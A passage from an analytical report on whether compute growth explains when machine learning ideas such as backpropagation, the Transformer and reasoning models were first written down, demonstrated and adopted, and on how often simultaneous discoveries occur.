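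Language models add a new way for ideas to leak, because a model can learn another model's methods from text on the web that nobody on the team has read. DeepSeek acknowledges that V3's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. The data ended in July 2024, so it could not have included anything o1 produced after its release, but it could have included worked solutions by earlier models.

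### Knowing that a solution exists

Merton thought that news of a discovery stops other people who are working toward it. OpenAI's announcement would be expected to encourage them instead, because it didn't include the method. Groups that wanted a reasoning model still had to build one, but now they knew it could be done.

The knowledge matters most after a failure. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 30% chance that reinforcement learning on chains of thought works in large models. It runs three experiments on small models, and all fail. If the method works only in large models, let us say that each small experiment had an 80% chance of failing anyway, and if the method never works, each was certain to fail. The laboratory should now put the chance that the method works at

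$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8^3}{0.3 \times 0.8^3 + 0.7} \approx 18\%$$

A laboratory that had started out 95% confident, because another had announced a success, would still be 91% confident. It would try a larger model, while the first laboratory might well give up. After its failures, DeepSeek tried larger models, with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and these improved substantially. We can't tell whether it would have persisted without o1.

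The two final training runs would fit into less than two weeks of the four months after the announcement. R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 chips, and R1 took about another 80. DeepSeek puts the cost at $294,000, which includes creating training examples but not the base model or the failed attempts. Replication was cheap for a group that already had a strong base model and a good reason to persist.

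### Dates inside closed laboratories

Nobody outside OpenAI knows when its researchers first wrote the idea down or first saw it work. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* introduces an interview with three people who worked on o1 under the name Project Strawberry, and describes combining language models with AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning as a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories. Other laboratories were evidently looking for something similar, and some may have made progress in private.

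OpenAI had a working method for o1 no later than September 2024. To know how much earlier, we would need a dated memo or training log, like the unpublished essay that lets historians date Darwin's theory to 1844.

If the compute in a typical training run grows fourfold a year, as in the toy model of noticing and switching, each year that a demonstration is kept private makes the compute available at the time look four times larger than it was. An idea that OpenAI had shown to work internally in 2023 would then seem to have needed more compute than it did.

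Secrecy also distorts the count of multiples. It hides independent discoveries, so there may be more multiples than we know of. But an announcement can prompt several groups to publish at once, creating clusters that look like multiples but whose timing has little to do with when the means of discovery became available.

### Large and small base models

Claim B says that researchers need compute to tell good ideas from bad. It would explain much of the delay after 2022 if reinforcement learning on chains of thought works only above some level of compute. DeepSeek's experiments provide some evidence on whether it does. Besides R1-Zero, the team trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps. It also tried distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate about 800,000 examples the team had prepared with R1.

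| Model | Training after the base model | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning | 77.9% | 75.8% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Distillation | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2-Math, 7 billion | Reinforcement learning | 22.3% | not reported | not reported |
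| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | Distillation | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |

The distilled 32-billion-parameter model nearly matched R1-Zero on AIME, so a model of that size can carry out the reasoning, even though it did not learn to do so through reinforcement learning. The large model appears to have been necessary for finding good chains of reasoning, but much less so for using them.

The large and medium-sized base models took about the same compute to train, so the table isn't evidence of a compute threshold. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion tokens, so the 32-billion-parameter version took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Something other than raw compute must explain the difference in results, perhaps V3's larger total size, its training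 text, or how well DeepSeek's settings suited each model.

Results for 7-billion-parameter models are also inconsistent. The early one failed, but Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. Qwen2-Math is specialised for mathematics, so suitable training text may partly make up for small size.

A gradual threshold would not be surprising, because the model learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If it solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of 16 is useful is

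$$1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$$

At V3's starting rate of 15.6% on AIME, this is 93%. It falls to 15% at a starting rate of 1%, and to 1.6% at 0.1%, so a model at 0.1% would need almost 60 times as many groups as V3 to get the same number it can learn from. These figures assume that all problems are equally hard. In practice a weak model can start with easier ones, which makes the threshold even less sharp.

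### When the test became affordable

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 101,000 hours of chip time. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75% of the chip time DeepSeek had used to train the base model. Its share of the arithmetic was probably even smaller, because most of the work is generating text, which uses chips inefficiently even with the form of speculative decoding that DeepSeek added.

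Base models were being trained with nearly as much compute as V3 well before 2024. PaLM, the 540-billion-parameter model that Google announced in April 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, three quarters as much as V3. But V3 was far better at mathematics, thanks to two and a half more years of work on designs and training text. Judged by compute alone, the test became possible in 2022, the year of STaR, but 2024 is more plausible if the test required a base model that could already solve some hard problems.

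This partly supports Claim B. Researchers needed a strong base model to see how well the idea worked, and strong base models take a lot of compute. But other ideas had also improved those models, so compute was only part of what made the old idea testable.

### How the gains vary with size and training

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, looked for the effect of size more systematically. They applied GRPO to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using over 50,000 mathematics problems. The share of unsolved test problems, L, fell with reinforcement learning compute C roughly as

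$$L \propto C^{-k(N)}, \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

N is the number of parameters, and K_max and N_0 are constants fitted to the results. With a larger k, each doubling of compute removes a larger share of the remaining failures: about 7% if k is 0.1, and about 13% if it is 0.2. Larger models had a larger k, but the increase slowed beyond 32 billion parameters. When compute was limited, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion one because it could be trained for more steps with the same compute. An equation of the same form also fitted the results for Meta's Llama 3 models.

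Even the smallest models improved, so there was no sharp threshold in this range. This result differs from DeepSeek's early failures, but Tan and colleagues used different base models and presented the problems from easiest to hardest, which gives a weak model something to learn from at the start.

Khatri and colleagues kept the model fixed in most of their experiments and compared training methods, using more than 400,000 hours of chip time in total. They found that the success rate R levels off:

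$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R_0 is the initial success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Different methods have different ceilings, and one that does better in a short run can do worse in a long one. Suppose two methods start at 20% with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and makes half of its possible gain in 1,000 hours, while the second has a ceiling of 61% and needs 3,000 hours to make half of its gain. After 1,000 hours the first is at 35% and the second at 30%, but after 10,000 hours the first is at 47% and the second at 52%.

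The usual measure of an improvement, compute-equivalent gain, isn't useful here. The first method can't reach 55% with any amount of compute, so the second method's gain at that level is infinite. A small technical fix can also raise the ceiling substantially. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the model's last layer with more precise numbers, the ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. DeepSeek's poor result with the 32-billion-parameter model may therefore be partly due to the training method of early 2025, and a better method might narrow the gap with distillation.

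Khatri and colleagues could predict the later part of a long run from its earlier part, which somewhat reduces the need for huge experiments. But their predictions usually left out the first 1,500 hours of chip time, and one of their long runs used 100,000 hours. They complain that the dependence on large experiments "sidelines most of the academic community", as we would expect if claim B were true of this field.

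Two studies examine how to divide a compute budget. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size grows as a power of training compute, and notes that there are still few such studies. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go* (2026) holds compute roughly fixed and compares using it for a larger model, more search, more learning or better feedback. Neither study directly addresses what matters for dating the idea, which is how large the compute-equivalent gain of reinforcement learning is and whether it grows.

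### Adoption and the unproven effect of scale

Leading laboratories adopted the method within about a year. Khatri and colleagues describe it as central to training language models by October 2025, and report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1. This fits claim C, that compute makes an idea worth adopting, in one respect. A reasoning model takes a lot of compute every time someone uses it, so it is worth running only if right answers are valuable or tokens are cheap. On a set of contest problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of thinking, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens.

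Distillation weakens another prediction of Claim C, that a method will spread from the largest runs to smaller ones. DeepSeek released six distilled models, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME against 9.3% for GPT-4o. People who could not afford large-scale reinforcement learning could get some of its benefits almost immediately, because DeepSeek had already done the training.

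Forethought thinks it "rather likely" that the gains from this kind of training depend strongly on scale, as the Transformer's do in ordinary training, but finds no conclusive evidence. It points out that a model must sometimes succeed before training can reinforce its successes, and that small models level off far below large ones. The results from DeepSeek, Tan and Khatri are broadly consistent with this, but they show how the outcome changes with model size or training length, not how much compute the method saves over an older one.

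A clean experiment would be difficult to design because reinforcement learning comes after several other stages of training, each of which can change the result. Forethought also suspects that the main benefit of reinforcement learning is better performance on problems unlike those in training, for which there is no agreed measure. Tan and colleagues saw little such benefit. Their models improved on new mathematics problems but hardly at all on code or science, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. However, their training used only mathematics, while DeepSeek's also included code, science and logic, so we cannot tell from the two sets of results how far the gains carry over when the training is broader.

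## Which date follows compute

The table below lists all the cases, adds mixture of experts, and treats digits and photographs as separate demonstrations of convolutional networks. The wait for a demonstration runs from when the idea was first written down, and the wait for spread runs from the demonstration until the idea was normal among people working on that kind of problem.

| Idea | First writing | Demonstration at scale | Spread | Wait for demonstration | Wait for spread | Compute of the demonstration (FLOP) | Was that compute available earlier? |
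|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970 | 1986 | 1987 | 16 years | 1 year | 10^7 to 6 × 10^8 | Yes, by 1964 |
| Convolutional networks, digits | 1980 | by 1997 | 1990s | about 17 years | almost none | 6 × 10^10 (1989 version) | Yes, by 1964 on a supercomputer |
| Convolutional networks, photographs | 1980 | 2012 | 2014 | 32 years | 2 years | 4.5 × 10^17 | By a few years at most, at an affordable price |
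| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 2017 | 2024 | 26 years | 7 years | about 2 × 10^19 | By about 2 years |
| Variational autoencoders | 2013 | 2014 | 2016–17 | under 1 year | about 3 years | 5 × 10^13 to 10^15 | Yes, by about a decade |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2017 | 2018 | none | 1 year | 3 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^19 | Yes, by 3 years or so |
| Speculative decoding | 2022 | 2022 | 2024 | none | 2 years | very little | Yes, by 2018 with small models |
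| Reasoning models | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2 years | 1 year | about 3 × 10^24, mostly for the base model | By 2 years, counting FLOP alone |

The figures for the Transformer come from *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), which also notes that a rival convolutional translation system had used 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, about 50 times as much as the larger Transformer. For the Transformer and mixture of experts, the last column assumes that affordable compute grew fourfold a year from what AlexNet used in 2012. The compute figure for reasoning models is DeepSeek's, because OpenAI has not published its own.

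Under a different standard of completeness, the first writing would move to 1982 for backpropagation, 2018 for speculative decoding and 2025 for reasoning models.

### Reading the table against the three claims

The wait for a demonstration ranges from nothing to 32 years, with a median of nine. The wait for spread has a median of only a year and a half, and mixture of experts is the only case above three years. Once an idea had publicly beaten its rivals, people who worked on the same problem usually took it up quickly. (People outside the field took longer. Backpropagation came into general use only with neural networks themselves, after 2012.)

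Other successes, like OpenAI's announcement of o1, have prompted quick imitation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first one did. Its examples include AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little information was public.

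The cases give little support to claim A, that researchers need compute to think of an idea. Backpropagation, convolutional networks and mixture of experts were written down long before anyone had the compute that their later successes used. Variational autoencoders, the Transformer and speculative decoding worked almost as soon as someone wrote them down, but suitable machines had existed for years. Compute did help create the problems that the Transformer and speculative decoding solved, which is the only form of claim A that the cases support.

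Claim B, that researchers need compute to tell good ideas from bad, fits convolutional networks for photographs best, and reasoning models and mixture of experts fairly well. It fails for variational autoencoders, and for backpropagation and digit recognition, where researchers could have run the test about two decades earlier. The Transformer is in between, with a delay of a few years that was partly due to a lack of other components.

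So claim B mostly holds where the demonstration used a lot of compute for its time. This is weak evidence, for the same reason as the GPT-4 example. A smaller run might have convinced people in 2015 that mixture of experts worked, in which case the two-year figure in the table is too low.

Claim C, that compute makes an idea worth adopting, has to explain the delay between an idea being shown to work and being adopted, but in most cases that delay is short. Mixture of experts is the main exception, and multi-query attention, a smaller invention, is another. An ordinary Transformer runs several attention calculations in parallel, each with its own keys and values, which the chip must reread from memory as it generates text. In 2019 Noam Shazeer had all the calculations share one set of keys and values. In his tests, the time to generate each token fell from 46 microseconds to 3.8, with almost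 no loss in translation quality. Adoption was slow at first, but the method later became important in large models such as Google's PaLM.

Shazeer's method was probably not adopted sooner because few people in 2019 were running language models large enough, or for enough users, to need it. Henry Josephson, in a guest post for Epoch AI, writes that its benefits were not immediately apparent because Shazeer tested it mainly on small models, for which memory was not a major concern. This is only partly right, since a twelvefold speed-up would have been easy to notice.

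Sanderson and colleagues also looked for such growth in training, trying several methods on language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Multi-query attention had a compute-equivalent gain of 0.67x in the smaller model and 0.93x in the larger one, where a value below 1x means that the method made training less efficient. Sparse attention, in which each token is compared with only some of the earlier tokens, rose from 0.52x to 0.96x.

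Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the larger model's figures have a problem. Both methods finished with a lower loss than the baseline, which by the paper's own definition should give a gain above 1x. The gain from rotary position codes, which the paper classifies as equally useful at every scale, fell from 1.87x to 1.35x. I therefore give these experiments little weight as evidence for claim C.

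Sanderson and colleagues also note that researchers may often discover a method in small experiments even if it helps mainly in large ones, which is consistent with claim C.

### A catalogue of 36 innovations

All the ideas in the table are famous, and some are there because their delays are interesting. A fairer test would start with everything that went into a modern system. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) comes close. (Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is not the Barnett who co-wrote the essay on technological determinism.) It catalogues 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3 during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Barnett chose these models because they were the best open ones when they came out and their developers had described the training in detail.

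He included an innovation, whether or not it was well known, only if the developers had used it or cited it as the inspiration for something they used. He then read each innovation's original paper and added up the compute for every model trained in it, including comparison runs. He also recorded the total speed of the hardware. For the original Transformer paper, the compute adds up to 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight graphics chips. The larger of the two main models accounts for more than half of that.

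Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Most of these are ways to spread a training run over many chips. They leave the mathematical result unchanged, so a few training steps are enough to test them, but the test can still take a lot of hardware. The experiments for one such scheme, PTD-P, ran on chips with a combined speed equal to about 480 of Nvidia's H100s. A researcher with one graphics card could have thought of PTD-P but could hardly have shown that it worked.

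Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible if compute had been capped. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have allowed about half. A hardware cap of eight H100s would also have allowed about half, although 13 of the 36 innovations have no hardware figure. He concluded that such caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

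This counts against a strong version of claim B, in which every good idea needs a very large run to be shown to work. Josephson has argued that the "small" experiments of leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which outsiders cannot match. That is true of some entries in the catalogue but evidently not all.

Among the innovations that needed more than a negligible amount, the compute per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.86 to 3.38. The computing power a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. But the compute in notable training runs grew faster still, by 4.1-fold a year according to an estimate cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Over six years, these rates imply a 260-fold increase for the experiments and a 4,750-fold increase for the training runs:

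$$\frac{4.1^6}{2.53^6} \approx \frac{4{,}750}{260} \approx 18$$

The experiments behind a typical innovation therefore became about 18 times smaller relative to the models that might use it. If researchers needed a nearly full-sized run to recognise a good idea, the two rates should have been about the same.

### What the catalogue leaves out

The totals cover only what researchers reported in the final paper. They leave out failed experiments and ideas that researchers tried and dropped, so they underestimate the compute used in the whole search for an innovation, perhaps by a lot. They also overestimate the compute needed for the smallest convincing test, because under a cap on compute researchers would probably have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner. We don't know the size of either error.

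For claim B, the most serious omission is later validation. An original paper may show a gain in a small model, but a company about to spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run will want to see the gain in a larger one. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". In the same newsletter, Epoch AI suggests that training on human ratings and training for reasoning would both plausibly have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2, even though people could have had the ideas then. The catalogue leaves out reasoning methods, other training done after pretraining, and whatever closed companies discovered and kept secret.

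The catalogue is therefore good evidence that many ideas can pass a first test with little compute, but weaker evidence about how much compute a developer needs before it will use them.

### From publication to use

Barnett lists the date of each innovation but does not calculate the lag before its use, so the lags below are this report's own calculations from his appendix. For innovations used in Llama 3, including the five also used in DeepSeek-V3, the lag ends on 23 July 2024, the date of the Llama 3 paper. For those used only in DeepSeek-V3, it ends on 27 December 2024.

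The median lag is 856 days, or 2.3 years. The middle half of the innovations had lags between about 11 months and 4.7 years. Two have no lag, because the developers first described them in the same papers as the models. The longest lag, almost 11 years, was for warp specialization, a 2014 technique that gives different groups of threads on a graphics chip different jobs. Without the innovations that Meta and DeepSeek developed for their own models, the median rises to 2.6 years.

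These lags are upper bounds on the time to first use in each model family, because earlier models had already used some of the innovations. The lag for rotary position codes, for example, is three and a half years measured to Llama 3 but only about two measured to the first LLaMA, in February 2023. Other companies may have used some of the innovations even earlier.

The sample is also biased in the other direction, toward short lags. Fourteen of the 36 innovations date from 2023 or 2024, so they could not have taken more than two years to be adopted. The sample leaves out papers from those years whose ideas entered a model only in 2025 or 2026, which would have had longer lags, and ideas that nobody has used yet.

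The choice of first document matters as much here as in the famous cases. The catalogue dates DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts to January 2024, which gives a lag of less than a year. Dating it to 1991 would make the lag about 33 years and raise the mean lag from 3.0 years to 3.9, though the median would hardly change. Most of the catalogue's entries are improvements to ideas that already worked, so it is not surprising that they were adopted faster than backpropagation or convolutional networks.

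We can also use the lags to check claim B. If the compute needed for testing held innovations back, the nine that needed almost no operations should have come into use sooner than the others. Their median lag was longer, at 3.3 years against 2.3. Nine is a small group, however, and claim C offers a reasonable explanation for the longer lag, because a developer has no use for a way to spread training over thousands of chips until it has that many.

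### How long other inventions waited

In *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?*, Brian Potter, who writes the technology history newsletter Construction Physics, tried to measure such waits for technology in general. He took a list of 190 major inventions and asked an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, how much earlier each could have appeared, so the dates of first possibility are a language model's judgements. The model gave dates for 166 of the inventions. Most of the rest were scientific discoveries, such as X-rays, or lucky accidents.

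The model estimated when a team of skilled engineers and craftsmen, given five years in a well-equipped workshop of the period, could have built a working example. The team could invent one simple precursor along the way and learn from experiments, but could not discover new science. The model gave two dates for each invention. The "earliest plausible" date allows for some luck. The "straightforward" date is when several independent teams would probably have succeeded, so it is in effect a forecast of when the invention should have become a multiple.

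(Roughly) Daily, a blog that reprints much of the article, gives the results. Of the inventions, 107 (64%) appeared within 50 years of the earliest plausible date. Measured from the straightforward date, 150 (90%) appeared within 50 years and more than half within 10. For 30 inventions, the gap from the earliest plausible date averaged more than a century, and for eight of those it was more than a thousand years. Waits were longest in medicine and shortest in electronics. All 60 inventions made after 1900 appeared within 50 years of the straightforward date, and three quarters within 10.

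Potter's main conclusion is that we mostly don't wait very long for new inventions. *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls this reassuring. It contrasts the airplane, which was possible from the late 1880s and which the Wright brothers flew in 1903, with the stethoscope and general anaesthesia, which came very late. But 50 years is a generous limit for a short wait. Every wait in the table of machine learning ideas is under that limit, including the 32 years for convolutional networks, which is most of a researcher's career.

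Potter had the AI find sources for the checkable claims about 20 of the inventions, then looked at the sources himself and found that about 97% of the claims were right. This check does not settle whether the model correctly identified the factor holding each invention back, which is a matter of judgement. The model also had access to the date each invention actually appeared, which may have biased its estimates towards that date, and Potter does not vouch for their accuracy.

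The shorter waits after 1900 may be partly an artefact as well. Potter's list ends around 1970, so an invention that became possible in 1930 and appeared in 1990 is not on it. The same bias shortens the lags in the catalogue of innovations for language models.

Potter also dates a different event from any in the table. He asks when someone could have built a working example, useful or not, so he dates the ballpoint pen to John Loud's version of 1888, although practical pens came only in the 1930s. For many ideas, a working example comes after the first description but before the demonstration that the idea beats the established method. In *The Invention Algorithm*, published in Construction Physics, Potter finds that the first milestone in an invention is almost always a basic concept of how the parts will produce the desired effect.

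His example is the maser, the forerunner of the laser. Charles Townes worked out the concept on an envelope on a park bench. According to the historian Joan Bromberg, the physics had been known for over 30 years and the engineering was familiar too, but in 1951 American physicists and engineers did not know each other's fields well enough to combine them naturally. The history of backpropagation is similar, since control theorists and numerical analysts had the method while neural network researchers were still looking for one. A graph of available hardware would not have helped much to predict the date in either case.

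### What a forecaster can infer

Compute trends are more useful for predicting when known ideas will become useful than for predicting when people will think of new ones. The evidence that they are a poor guide to new ideas is stronger than the evidence that they are a good guide to when known ideas will become useful. New compute alone did not determine when someone first wrote the idea down in any of the cases. A forecaster in 2012 who knew exactly how much compute there would be in 2017 could have predicted that someone would want to train language models on highly parallel chips, but not that they would use self-attention to do it.

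Known ideas are easier, provided that someone has measured how their gains grow. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows roughly as the 0.28 power of the compute given to the LSTM. If that compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the gain rises by nearly half each year:

$$4.1^{0.28} \approx 1.48$$

If growth slowed to twofold, the gain would rise by only about a fifth, even if researchers kept having ideas at the same rate. Forecasts that extrapolate past algorithmic progress as though it were independent of compute may therefore be too high if hardware progress slows.

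For an idea whose gain nobody has measured, a compute trend gives only the earliest possible date. The actual date came soon after that for photographs and about two decades after it for backpropagation. A forecaster should add time for missing data, missing components and neglect, and should expect the largest error when the necessary test needs little compute, because a lack of compute is then unlikely to be the cause of the delay.

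Judging roughly from the lags in the catalogue, most of what would go into a leading open model of 2024 was already public in 2022. By the calculation above, 26 of the 36 innovations were public a year before the models that used them, and 21 were public two years before. A forecaster would still have needed test results or very good judgement to pick out those 21 from the thousands of other papers on machine learning.

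A forecast should specify which event it predicts. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complains that people without a technical background confuse ongoing research with the claim that it is about to change everything, and he puts the move from a well-engineered product to mass adoption on a separate time scale. Growth in compute can help predict when a company will adopt mixture of experts without helping much to predict when someone will invent its successor.

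## How mixing the dates changes the evidence

Two discoveries count as simultaneous only if their dates mark the same kind of event. It is easy to break this rule by accident, for example by comparing the year one group described a method with the year another showed that it worked. To judge how much such mistakes matter, we first need to know how often simultaneous discoveries occur in a sample that was not chosen for its famous examples.

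### How common multiples are

Clancy reviews several attempts to measure how often researchers lose a discovery to someone else. In spring 1966 Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Of these, 63% had lost a discovery this way at least once in their careers, and 1.2% had already lost the one they were working on. If the average respondent was halfway through a project, about 2.5% of projects end this way.

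Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, keep much better records. They deposit each finished structure in the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until publication. These records let Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, identify when two teams had finished the same work without knowing of each other. About 5% of 67,297 projects were in such a race, and the chance that a rival's structure came out between a team's own deposit and its release was 2.9%. Among projects similar to a promising paper headed for a top journal, the chance was 8.1%. Structural biologists who imagined themselves in that position guessed 27%. Merton took scientists' worry about being first as evidence that most discoveries are potential multiples, but this survey suggests that they worry too much.

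Other methods give rates of simultaneous discovery from a few percent to almost zero. *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine* (Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues, 2020) covers 3,488 new technical terms in that field's papers between 2007 and 2011. More than one paper introduced the same term in the same year in 197 cases, or 5.6%. Clancy thinks 2 to 3% is more plausible, because some of those papers may share an author. Michaël Bikard searched a database of 29.3 million papers for pairs of biomedical papers that other scientists habitually cite side by side, and found 10,927 pairs. But both papers in a pair needed at least five citations, and Bikard had to have the full text of at least three papers that cited both, so many real simultaneous discoveries could not qualify. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something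 first, equal to about 0.02% of the patents from a similar period.

### From a yearly chance to twenty years

Merton's argument depends on whether someone else would eventually have made a discovery. If p is the chance per year that a rival publishes a given idea, the chance that nobody has published it after t years is

$$(1-p)^t$$

If each idea had a 2 to 3% chance of being discovered each year, 54 to 67% of ideas would still be undiscovered after 20 years, compared with 12% if the chance were 10%. Clancy concludes that if we erased a random paper from history, probably nobody would reproduce it within two decades, but that many people could discover the most important ideas.

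The result depends on the period that the percentage covers. Clancy assumes that a project takes a year, and notes that if it takes two, the share still unfound rises to between 74 and 82%. Adjusting for the period in structural biology lowers the share instead, because the 2.9% covers only the time between deposit and release, usually two to six months. If the chance were the same in every later period of that length, only 3 to 31% of the structures would remain unsolved after 20 years. The chance probably isn't constant, since rivals who respond to the same new technique tend to finish at about the same time.

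The formula also assumes that all ideas are equally easy to find. If they were, the number of discoverers per idea should follow a Poisson distribution, which describes random events that occur at a constant rate. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) examined four collections of multiples, including Merton's own, and found a long tail, with a few discoveries that had far more discoverers than a Poisson distribution allows. Suppose that 90% of ideas have a 1% yearly chance of discovery and the other 10% have a 20% chance, for an average of 2.9%. After 20 years, nearly all the easy ideas have been found, but about 74% of all the ideas are still unfound, compared with about 55% if every idea had a 2.9% chance.

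### Ideas that look important in advance

Researchers put the most effort into finding what they expect to be important. Clancy reports that the most popular group of similar proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. The popular proteins tended to be those whose papers could be expected to attract many citations, based on what was known before the work began. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* presents a model of scientific competition in which the projects with the most potential attract the most entrants.

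When an idea's importance becomes clear only later, few people work on it at first. Linnainmaa's method of tracing rounding errors attracted almost nobody in 1970, but by the early 1980s several capable people considered training hidden layers a central problem. Someone was probably much more likely to rediscover backpropagation in 1982 than in 1972, although the mathematics had not changed.

Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) finds a far higher rate than any of these studies, probably because it starts from 190 inventions between 1800 and 1970 that historians consider especially important. Potter counted only independent efforts, as far as possible, and found more than one for 105 of the inventions (55%). For 72 (38%), more than one effort succeeded or came close.

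Potter separates descriptions, serious attempts and successes, which is roughly the distinction between first writing and demonstration. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a kind of transistor in 1926, more than twenty years before Bell Labs did, but he almost certainly could not have made it work with the materials of his time. Potter counts this as a second description of the transistor, not a second success. Counting only successes and near-successes removes 33 of his 105 multiples and lowers the rate of multiples by 17 percentage points.

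### Attempts to count multiples in machine learning

*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) searched 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. It compared papers by the later work that descends from them, and found 483,809 candidate pairs, each made up of two papers from the same year with very similar descendants. Huang then removed pairs with an author in common, papers with fewer than three citations from other ICLR papers, and papers without a clear topic. Of the 162 remaining pairs, four were on the same topic, and Huang confirmed one of these.

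Even that pair is doubtful. Judging by their titles, one paper is about which lengths matter when a robot fits objects together, and the other presents a benchmark for safe manipulation by robot hands. Huang also reports a rate of 0.20%, but this is the share of the 483,809 candidate pairs that passed a citation check, not a share of papers, so we cannot compare it with the 2 to 3% from other fields. The search also misses any pair with one paper outside ICLR, and it starts too late to include the variational autoencoder.

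*More of the same?* (2026) searched eight fields, including machine learning, for papers that express the same idea. It found 139 pairs in 2025, 5.38 times the yearly average for 2015 to 2020 (about 26). The total does not separate machine learning from the other fields, and similar papers may not have been written independently. Machine learning therefore has no reliable base rate, and the best we can do is borrow one from biology.

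### How a count becomes too high

Comparing different events can make two results look like twins when they aren't. The four months between OpenAI's announcement of o1 and DeepSeek's paper run from a demonstration to a first writing, though they look like the gap between twins. OpenAI's first writing is secret, so we don't know how far apart the two first writings are.

The same mistake makes discoveries of backpropagation appear to cluster in 1982, because it mixes the date of Rumelhart's private derivation with the dates of documents by Parker and Werbos. The cluster disappears if we compare each person's earliest document, since Werbos's thesis dates from 1974.

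Another source of error is knowledge of the first discovery, because a result may look like a second discovery even though the first one helped to produce it. Thomas Hancock apparently began work on his process for vulcanizing rubber only after he had obtained a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. Hill and Stein find that when a rival publishes a protein structure before a team has finished its own, the team is about 8 percentage points more likely to use a technique that takes a known structure as a template.

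The share of dependent cases can be large. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), the physics study whose method Huang adapted, examined 80 highly cited papers that looked like simultaneous discoveries. Of these, 34 were independent discoveries and 30 came from authors who had spread the same findings over several papers. Painter and colleagues found a smaller share of dependent cases, judging 19 of 22 simultaneous papers to be independent.

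A broad enough description can also make different ideas count as the same one. Li and colleagues count papers as versions of the same breakthrough if they displace the same older paper, which means roughly that later researchers cite the new paper without citing the old one. One of their examples is the structure of DNA, where papers by Watson and Crick and by Franklin and Gosling both displaced an incorrect model by Pauling and Corey. Li and colleagues call Franklin and Gosling's proposal independent, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray data before they built their model, so their work depended partly on hers.

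Papers can displace the same predecessor for different reasons. Li and colleagues found that a highly disruptive paper and its most-cited reference belong to the same field 62% of the time, compared with the 1.5% they would expect by chance. The other 38% of pairs may not address the same problem.

Suppose a broad idea has ten narrower versions, and rivals find each of them at a rate of 0.02 a year. The chance that someone else finds the same narrow version within a year is 2%, but the chance that someone finds any of the ten is 18%. The 18% figure can support a claim about the broad idea, but not a claim that a particular version, such as the Transformer, was about to appear anyway. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, Bikard's database gives four measures of how alike the papers in each pair are, so users can set their own threshold for similarity.

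### Exposure time

Slow spread alone can produce multiple independent discoveries of an idea, because the longer a field ignores it, the more chances others have to rediscover it. Suppose researchers who don't know of an idea rediscover it at a rate of 0.1 times a year. An idea that goes unnoticed for 25 years is then rediscovered 2.5 times on average, and one that everybody learns about within a year is rediscovered 0.1 times. The chance of at least one rediscovery is 92% for the first idea and about 10% for the second, although both were equally easy to find.

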